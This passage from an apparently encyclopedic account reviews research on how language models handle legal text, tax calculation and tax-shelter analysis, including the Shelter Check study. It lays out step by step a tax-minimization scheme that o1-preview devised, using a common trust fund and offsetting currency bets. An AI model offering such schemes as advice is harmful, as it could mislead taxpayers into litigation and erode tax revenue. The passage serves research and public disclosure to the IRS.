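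Some of GPT-3's errors came from using the wrong text rather than from faulty reasoning. In one SARA case, it had to decide whether Alice's relationship to Bob fell under the subparagraph on fathers and mothers. It correctly worked out that she was his stepmother, but then used the text of the next subparagraph, on stepparents, and wrongly answered yes. Lawyers and paralegals look up the text at a given citation all the time, so the team built a test of this skill. *BLT*, short for "Basic Legal Text" (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2024), tests models on 11 lookup tasks using three kinds of documents: invented statutes, the US Code, and depositions. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath, and a court reporter produces a transcript with numbered lines. In one task, the model is given a transcript and must return the exact text of a certain line. In another, it is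 given the text and must return the page and line number.

In one example, the researchers showed GPT-4o a transcript page of 15 lines and asked for line 7, but it returned line 6. GPT-4o made mistakes on 13 percent of these one-page prompts. On the shortest version of the whole test, average scores ranged from 66.3 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 97.0 percent for Claude 3.5, with GPT-4 at 92.5. Even Claude 3.5 scored only 80 percent at finding the text of a given transcript line. GPT-4o's average fell from 94.4 percent on the shortest version to 50.1 percent on the longest, which has up to 140 transcript pages, and GPT-4-turbo's fell from 86.2 to 19.7.

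In one task, the researchers made a small change to a real statute, such as replacing "and" with "or", and asked for the text of the changed provision. In 1,000 such prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the old wording 44 times and GPT-4o 10 times, presumably recalled from training. This error was rarer but could do more damage, because a lawyer who pasted in a newly amended law could get an answer based on the version that Congress had replaced.

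The researchers compared the models to "sloppy paralegals", so a lawyer would have to check every citation a model supplies. Ordinary software can find a numbered line without mistakes, but Blair-Stanek and colleagues argued that a lawyer would really ask for something like a citation proving that a plaintiff receives psychological care, which simple text matching can't find. That is a good reason to want models with this skill, though BLT does not test the harder request.

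Further training, called fine-tuning, easily fixed the poor scores. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 solved BLT examples, its score for finding the text of a transcript line rose from 32 to 99 percent, and it reached at least 98 percent on all 11 tasks. So the older model could learn the skill, at least for questions that the same program had generated. Fine-tuning helped much less with legal reasoning. On SARA's 276 yes-or-no cases, it raised the score from 54.3 to 60.9 percent, or 18 more correct answers, and some of that gain could be chance. BLT also soon became less useful for comparing models. The team had put the test online in November 2023, so the later training data for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 may have included the answers.

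### Asking the same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether models give the same answer when asked the same question again. It introduces the test with the case of James Shull, a judge the Virginia Supreme Court removed in 2007 after he decided a child custody question by tossing a coin.

The researchers took 500 federal appeals cases in which the three judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions. The researchers then asked three models which party should win each case, 20 times per model, with "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, at zero. They called a model unstable on a question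 if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The o1 model, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers gave it. Instability was mostly model-specific, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three main models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not determine the cause because the companies keep the workings of their models secret. It may be that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order.

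The result is a strong argument against letting a single run of a model decide a court dispute, as some scholars have proposed. It also means that a lawyer who asks a model a close question once may not learn that it would give the opposite answer on another run. Asking the question several times would reveal some of these reversals at little cost.

Comparing the models to a coin toss overstates their instability. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, nearly all 20 answers agreed on a disproportionate number of the unstable questions. Experienced judges had also disagreed on these cases, and o1 had instructions to present both sides with equal strength. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis; the models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. The percentages therefore provide little evidence about routine questions with a clear answer.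 *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of words, also distinguishes picking the winner of a whole case from interpreting a disputed phrase.

The models also agreed with the courts only about as often as they would have by chance. The rate was 53.9 percent for GPT-4o, 52.9 percent for Claude 3.5 and 46.4 percent for Gemini 1.5. They agreed with one another far more often, 70 to 79 percent of the time. The summaries may have tilted some questions towards one side, which would explain part of the difference.

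### What later models do with SARA

In 2025, Holzenberger and Van Durme returned to SARA's 100 cases about tax owed, this time with William Jurayj of Johns Hopkins and without Blair-Stanek. Jurayj and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar. Answering directly, o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, got 56 right and GPT-5 got 76, compared with GPT-4's 31 two years earlier.

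They also had the models translate the statutes and the facts into a Prolog program, which then calculated the tax. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer. With this method, o3 got 75 cases right and 15 wrong and left 10 unanswered. GPT-5 got only 53 right, fewer than without Prolog, but its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13. When the researchers supplied SARA's handmade Prolog version of the statutes and five similar solved cases, GPT-5 got 86 right and 9 wrong.

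Jurayj and colleagues compared the methods in dollars. They charged each system for any tax it overstated and for 20 percent of any "substantial understatement", under the penalty rule behind SARA's original scoring. An unanswered case cost $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. By this measure, o3 cost $6,432 per case when it answered directly and $47 when it used Prolog, while GPT-5 with the handmade statutes cost about $16. The measure is lenient, because a system that understated every bill by $4,000 would be charged nothing, as the rule's minimum is $5,000. The cheapest method requires experts to translate the law by hand, which the team had ruled out for the whole tax code in its Shelter Check paper.

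The highest scores on the original cases for models working without Prolog come from *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9 percent on the yes-or-no cases, and GPT-5.1 gave exact answers on 82.3 percent of the tax cases. But SARA has been online since 2020, so models may have trained on it. To check, the researchers asked models to pick SARA's original wording from a set of close paraphrases. From the results, they estimated Gemini 3 Pro's exposure to SARA at 90 percent or more and GPT-4o's at 25 to 29 percent.

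The team then changed the numbers in the cases and the statutes. On yes-or-no cases that involve calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99 to 75 percent and GPT-5.1's from 97 to 73. Two older models with less exposure to the original cases, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, did not fall. This suggests that the newer models had relied on memory, the same problem that led the team to invent its own statutes in 2023. Some of the drop may have occurred because the false statements in the new cases were off by only 1 to 5 percent, which could make them harder to reject. When the models only translated the facts into Prolog and a handwritten program applied the rules, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98 percent before and after the changes.

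Accuracy also depends heavily on whether a model reasons before it answers. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, which reasons first, came within 10 percent of the correct tax on 96.7 percent of 91 SARA cases, while GPT-5.2, answering directly, did so on 29.7 percent. In the tests by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on got 72.9 percent exactly right.

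Sadowski and Chudziak also inserted contradictions into the facts, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models ignored the conflict and returned the answer to the original case 63 to 76 percent of the time, although the prompt allowed them to give no answer. When asked only to check the facts, the same models caught 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. A separate check before the calculation therefore takes little effort and is worthwhile for anyone who works from a client's own account.

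Language models still did poorly on SARA's hardest cases in 2026. *DeonticBench*, by Dou, Brena, Holzenberger, Van Durme and colleagues, uses 35 difficult tax cases from the 100. The best score was 44.4 percent, by o3 writing its own Prolog, although the models tested included the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Whole tax returns are even harder. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) uses returns with many more forms and rules than SARA. The best model in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32 percent of them without error. *Law And Order* (2026) reports that GPT-6 completed 38 percent of returns for tax year 2025 without error. GPT-6 got 83 percent of individual lines right, but an error on one line can carry through the rest of a return.

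## Testing whether AI can invent tax shelters, 2025 to 2026

The tests described so far mostly asked language models to read rules and apply them to facts. Shelter Check would also have to judge tax-minimization strategies and think of new ones. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested both abilities in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*

### Thirty-six known strategies

The team first needed strategies written out in enough detail for a model to check. They assembled 36 and named the dataset Shelter Check, after the project. Of these, 29 come from the IRS's register of "listed transactions", schemes that the agency has identified as abusive and requires taxpayers to report. Four come from court cases, two from well-known drafting flaws in the 2017 tax act, and one from an IRS news release. None of these sources has enough detail to copy a scheme, because the IRS does not want to publish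 instructions, so tax lawyers had to work out the missing steps. Each strategy took at least nine hours, and one took 40. Many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the dataset would have cost at least $355,000.

The dataset leaves out schemes that depend on an uncertain valuation, such as the underpriced patent transfers in Blair-Stanek's earlier articles. The remaining strategies depend on the wording of tax-law authorities. Twenty-one let the taxpayer avoid tax altogether through a clever reading, ten postpone tax, and five exploit differences between taxpayers, for example by moving income to someone who pays less tax.

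Strategy 1 is a version of the trust scheme from the team's 2022 proposal. Its file begins with extracts from the legal authorities and the background fact that a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The goals are for a US taxpayer to get the $80 loss and for the foreigner to keep property rights worth as much as the asset. Five steps follow. The fourth gives the US taxpayer a power over the second trust, and the scheme depends on that power. A legal analysis, also in numbered steps, explains why the tax result arguably follows. The file ends with a replacement for the fourth step that gives the power to the foreigner instead, so that the US taxpayer saves nothing. Every strategy in the dataset has a replacement step like this, which the team used to test whether models notice that a strategy fails.

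### Viable or correct

The researchers asked whether each strategy was "viable" and whether it was "correct." A strategy is viable if it has a reasonable basis in the legal authorities, which is enough under US law to avoid penalties when the taxpayer discloses it. It is correct only if those authorities fully support it. Many shelters are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope to avoid an audit because they would lose in court.

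The team put both questions to three reasoning models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

| Question | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this step of the analysis viable? (193 steps) | 193 | 193 | 185 |
| Is this step of the analysis correct? (193 steps) | 166 | 170 | 157 |
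| Is the strategy viable, given the analysis? (36) | 36 | 36 | 34 |
| Is the strategy correct, given the analysis? (36) | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Is the strategy viable, without the analysis? (36) | 35 | 35 | 34 |
| Is the strategy correct, without the analysis? (36) | 26 | 22 | 31 |
| Is the altered strategy viable? (36) | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Is the altered strategy correct? (36) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because the lawyers had shown drafts of their analysis to the same three models and revised it to address every legally valid objection. Some of Gemini's remaining objections were plainly wrong. For instance, it failed to account for the rule that a US company owes no tax on dividends from a wholly owned US subsidiary.

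The answers about correctness are harder to interpret because the study has no answer key showing which of the 36 strategies a court would uphold, and the IRS considers most of them abusive. All three models did respond to the stricter standard, saying yes less often when asked whether a strategy was correct. Gemini called 31 strategies correct without an analysis to read and only 27 with one, possibly because the analysis gave it more to criticize.

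The altered strategies have a right answer, because no tax lawyer would call any of them viable, but o3 called a third of them viable and Claude more than half. The models tended to assume helpful facts that the prompt did not contain. GPT-3 had a similar bias toward agreement when it answered questions about invented statutes. The lawyers had rewritten the altered steps to rule out unwarranted assumptions until none of the models called any altered strategy correct. Nobody would edit a real proposal that way before asking a model about it, so the new figures probably understate the problem.

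### From one missing step to a whole strategy

In the next test, the researchers blanked out one step of a strategy and asked the models to supply it. They used two strategies as solved examples, which left 144 steps to test from the other 34 strategies. An answer scored 3 if it meant the same as the missing step and 0 if it had nothing in common with it. At best, the models scored 3 on slightly more than half the steps. Gemini and o3 did better than Claude, and all three did best with one solved example in the prompt.

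o3 graded the answers, including its own. The team had checked automatic grading with older models. When o1 graded answers by Claude 3.5, its marks had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a lawyer's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports the overall result but does not rule out that o3 favoured its own answers.

In the hardest test, the researchers gave the models only the authorities, background facts and goals, and asked for a complete strategy. They used two older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available at the time. Each produced 36 strategies, and tax lawyers graded all 72. For the top grade of 3, a strategy had to work legally under the authorities in the prompt, meet the goals and fit basic commercial reality. It did not have to match the known strategy. A strategy that could not work even with substantial changes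 got 0.

Eleven of o1-preview's strategies and seven of Claude's earned a 3 from the lawyers. The average grade was 1.47 for o1-preview and 1.23 for Claude. Most of o1-preview's strategies got either a 3 or a 0. The low averages suggest that the models had not memorized the known shelters, since repeating one would have earned a 3.

In these experiments, rejecting bad strategies was at least as big an obstacle as inventing good ones. A success rate of 20 or 30 percent might be good enough for a large search if software could reject the failures cheaply. But when o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded some of the same strategies, their rank correlations with the lawyers were only 0.48, 0.30 and 0.48. Claude never gave a 0, and it graded half of the strategies higher than the lawyers had. The 2022 plan relied on human review, but expensive lawyers can't read the output of a search through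 billions of combinations.

### The strategy that o1-preview invented

One of o1-preview's 11 top-graded strategies seemed to be new. It uses a common trust fund. Banks created these funds to pool customers' assets and invest them more efficiently, according to InvestmentNews' *Tax Watch*. The fund pays no tax, but assigns its gains and losses to the participants, who report them on their own returns.

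The other ingredient is a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. An investor could once sell the losing bet in December, deduct the loss, and sell the winning bet in January, which moved the tax on the gain into the next year. Congress responded with section 1092 of the tax code, which generally postpones the deduction while the investor still holds the winning bet.

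In an example with invented figures, a taxpayer puts $8 million into a common trust fund, and two charities put in $1 million each. The fund calculates its income every month. It makes two offsetting bets on a currency, and soon one is up $1 million and the other is down $1 million.

1. In March the fund sells the losing bet. The taxpayer owns 80 percent of the fund and is assigned $800,000 of the loss.
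2. In April the taxpayer leaves with $8 million, because the fund as a whole is still worth $10 million.
3. In May the fund sells the winning bet. The $1 million gain goes to the charities, which owe no tax on it.

The taxpayer has lost nothing but claims an $800,000 deduction, which would save $200,000 at a 25 percent tax rate. Section 1092 does not postpone the loss, because the fund sold both bets in the same year. Larger bets would produce larger deductions, with no obvious limit.

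### How new the strategy was

The University of Maryland Carey School of Law credits Blair-Stanek's research with the first known tax-minimization strategy "generated entirely by AI". The model, o1-preview, devised the steps without help, but people had given it the authorities, facts and goals of strategy 17, a known shelter that also used common trust funds and straddles. Lawyers had already cut the authorities down to the passages that this shelter needed. The model therefore did not have to pick those passages out of all of tax law, which is a large part of the problem that the Shelter Check project set out to solve.

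The known shelter is evidently the one in IRS Notice 2003-54, *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter*. In its example, a bank's fund with two investors who are indifferent to tax makes offsetting currency bets and calculates its income monthly. The fund sells the winning bet first and assigns the gain to these investors. The next month, a taxpayer buys an 80 percent share, the fund sells the losing bet, and the taxpayer claims 80 percent of the loss.

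The taxpayer enters the old shelter after the gain but leaves the new one before it. Blair-Stanek and colleagues called the new strategy "fundamentally different" from the one in the notice in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, their November 2025 article in *Tax Notes Federal*. That seems generous, since the notice already includes the fund, the offsetting bets, the untaxed participants and the short accounting periods. o1-preview changed the order of events and added a way to use the accounting periods against section 1092, which the notice does not mention. A tax adviser who thought of that would probably get credit for a new variation, but not for a new kind of shelter.

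The claim to be first is easier to accept. The team's experts found no court decision, IRS document or other source that described the idea. The model might have seen it in an unpublished tax plan, but advisers guard such plans closely and could lose their licences for leaking one. For the same reason, a firm that had already found a strategy with AI would be unlikely to announce it. The *Tax Notes* article is more careful than the faculty page, claiming only the first "publicly disclosed" strategy from a language model. The team also became more cautious about novelty, changing "entirely novel" in the 2025 abstract to "apparently novel" in the abstract of *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI in March 2026.

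### Top marks, but "probably a loser in court"

The strategy received the highest grade for working legally. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote that it would let a sophisticated taxpayer arrange "arbitrarily large tax deductions". In the later *Tax Notes* article, however, they called it "probably a loser in court" and wrote that it seemed to pose little danger to the Treasury.

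The two papers do not explicitly reconcile these assessments, but much of the difference comes from the grading rules. The lawyers judged whether a strategy worked under the authorities in the prompt. A court would also consider the rest of tax law, including doctrines that judges developed to stop transactions whose only purpose is saving tax. In the team's terms, the strategy is probably viable but not correct. The same is true of many shelters that people have designed, so this is no reason to consider o1-preview's work worse than theirs. Still, "works legally" was a misleading description of the top grade, and readers who saw only the conference paper could easily think the strategy would save someone money.

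The 2003 notice shows how the government would challenge it. The IRS argued that offsetting bets left the fund's economic position unchanged and gave it no reasonable prospect of profit, so the losses were not deductible. The IRS could also disallow an individual's loss because the individual did not enter the transaction for profit. If the fund did not follow the banking rules for common trust funds, the agency would treat it as a partnership and reallocate the gains and losses to match the participants' economic interests. All three arguments seem to apply equally to a taxpayer who leaves early.

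Recent court decisions also favour the IRS. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one against a shelter used by the company Liberty Global. The court relied on the economic substance doctrine, under which courts disregard transactions that accomplish little besides saving tax. TaxProf Blog's *Avi-Yonah on the Revival of Economic Substance* (2026) quotes the Michigan law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah, who counts the ruling as the government's third victory in such cases.

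The team acknowledged that taxpayers would probably have to report the new strategy as well. The notice covers any "substantially similar" transaction, and the IRS reads that phrase broadly enough to include straddle shelters that use partnerships instead of common trust funds.

Tax scholars do not seem to have replied to the *Tax Notes* article in print, but commentators have discussed the underlying issue. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* argues that AI reads law too literally to handle anti-abuse doctrines, which depend on purpose, intent and context. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Posting Through the Singularity*, on the legal site Lawfare, that literal reading lets machines find loopholes before lawyers do. Both points fit o1-preview's strategy, which follows the words of the fund rules and section 1092 closely but would probably fail if a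 judge asked about its purpose. This fault could be acceptable in Shelter Check, because lawyers would review the output, but a client who took the model's answer as tax advice could end up in litigation.

### Who may see the strategies

The team put all its code online but only five of the 36 strategies, including numbers 1 and 17. It said it kept the other 31 private so that future models could not train on them, because such training would make later test results meaningless. It did not cite keeping them from tax avoiders as a reason, and it posted o1-preview's strategy in full, along with the prompt that produced it and a legal discussion. Researchers at the IRS received all 36 strategies and the one from o1-preview.

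Publishing this strategy probably did little harm, given its weakness in court and the reporting rules. The method is more worrying. An adviser could put a client's facts and goals into the same kind of prompt, and a large firm already employs people who can tell a promising answer from a bad one. The firm needs only one strategy good enough to sell, and a client who expects to escape an audit may be satisfied with a viable one. The IRS has to notice the strategy and then either challenge it or persuade Congress to change the law. But o1-preview was publicly available, so advisers could have tried this without the team's help, and the team at least warned the government by publishing. Blair-Stanek and colleagues called the result a "wake-up call" about the risk to tax revenues.

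The team acknowledged that the 36 strategies are a small sample and all American, and that building the dataset and grading the answers required debatable legal judgments. Newer models have since replaced every model in the study. The researchers promised to test new models on all 36 strategies and publish the results, but the newest models in the paper are from mid-2025. Later models' higher SARA scores suggest that they would be better at checking a legal analysis, but it is less clear that they would be better at inventing strategies or rejecting bad ones.

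Other researchers have looked for flaws in tax law by first translating it into code. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles let simulated taxpayers explore a formal model of the law and treated unusually profitable sequences of actions as possible loopholes. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) describes a Prolog program, written with the help of language models, that detected a known ambiguity in the tax exemption for home sales. Because of the ambiguity, one couple's exemption could be either $375,000 or $500,000. In an MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya set a language model acting as a tax planner against another acting as an auditor, and studied a single known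 scheme.

### Posts in 2026

Blair-Stanek finished his doctorate in 2026, and the University of Maryland Carey School of Law still lists him as a professor of law.

Georgetown Law also describes him as teaching tax law, finance and accounting. Its page for him gives no title or dates, so it is unclear whether he is visiting, teaching part-time or moving there. The page lists two papers he wrote with larger groups, one on errors in machine-generated legal analysis and one on how people and AI can work together to extract information from text.
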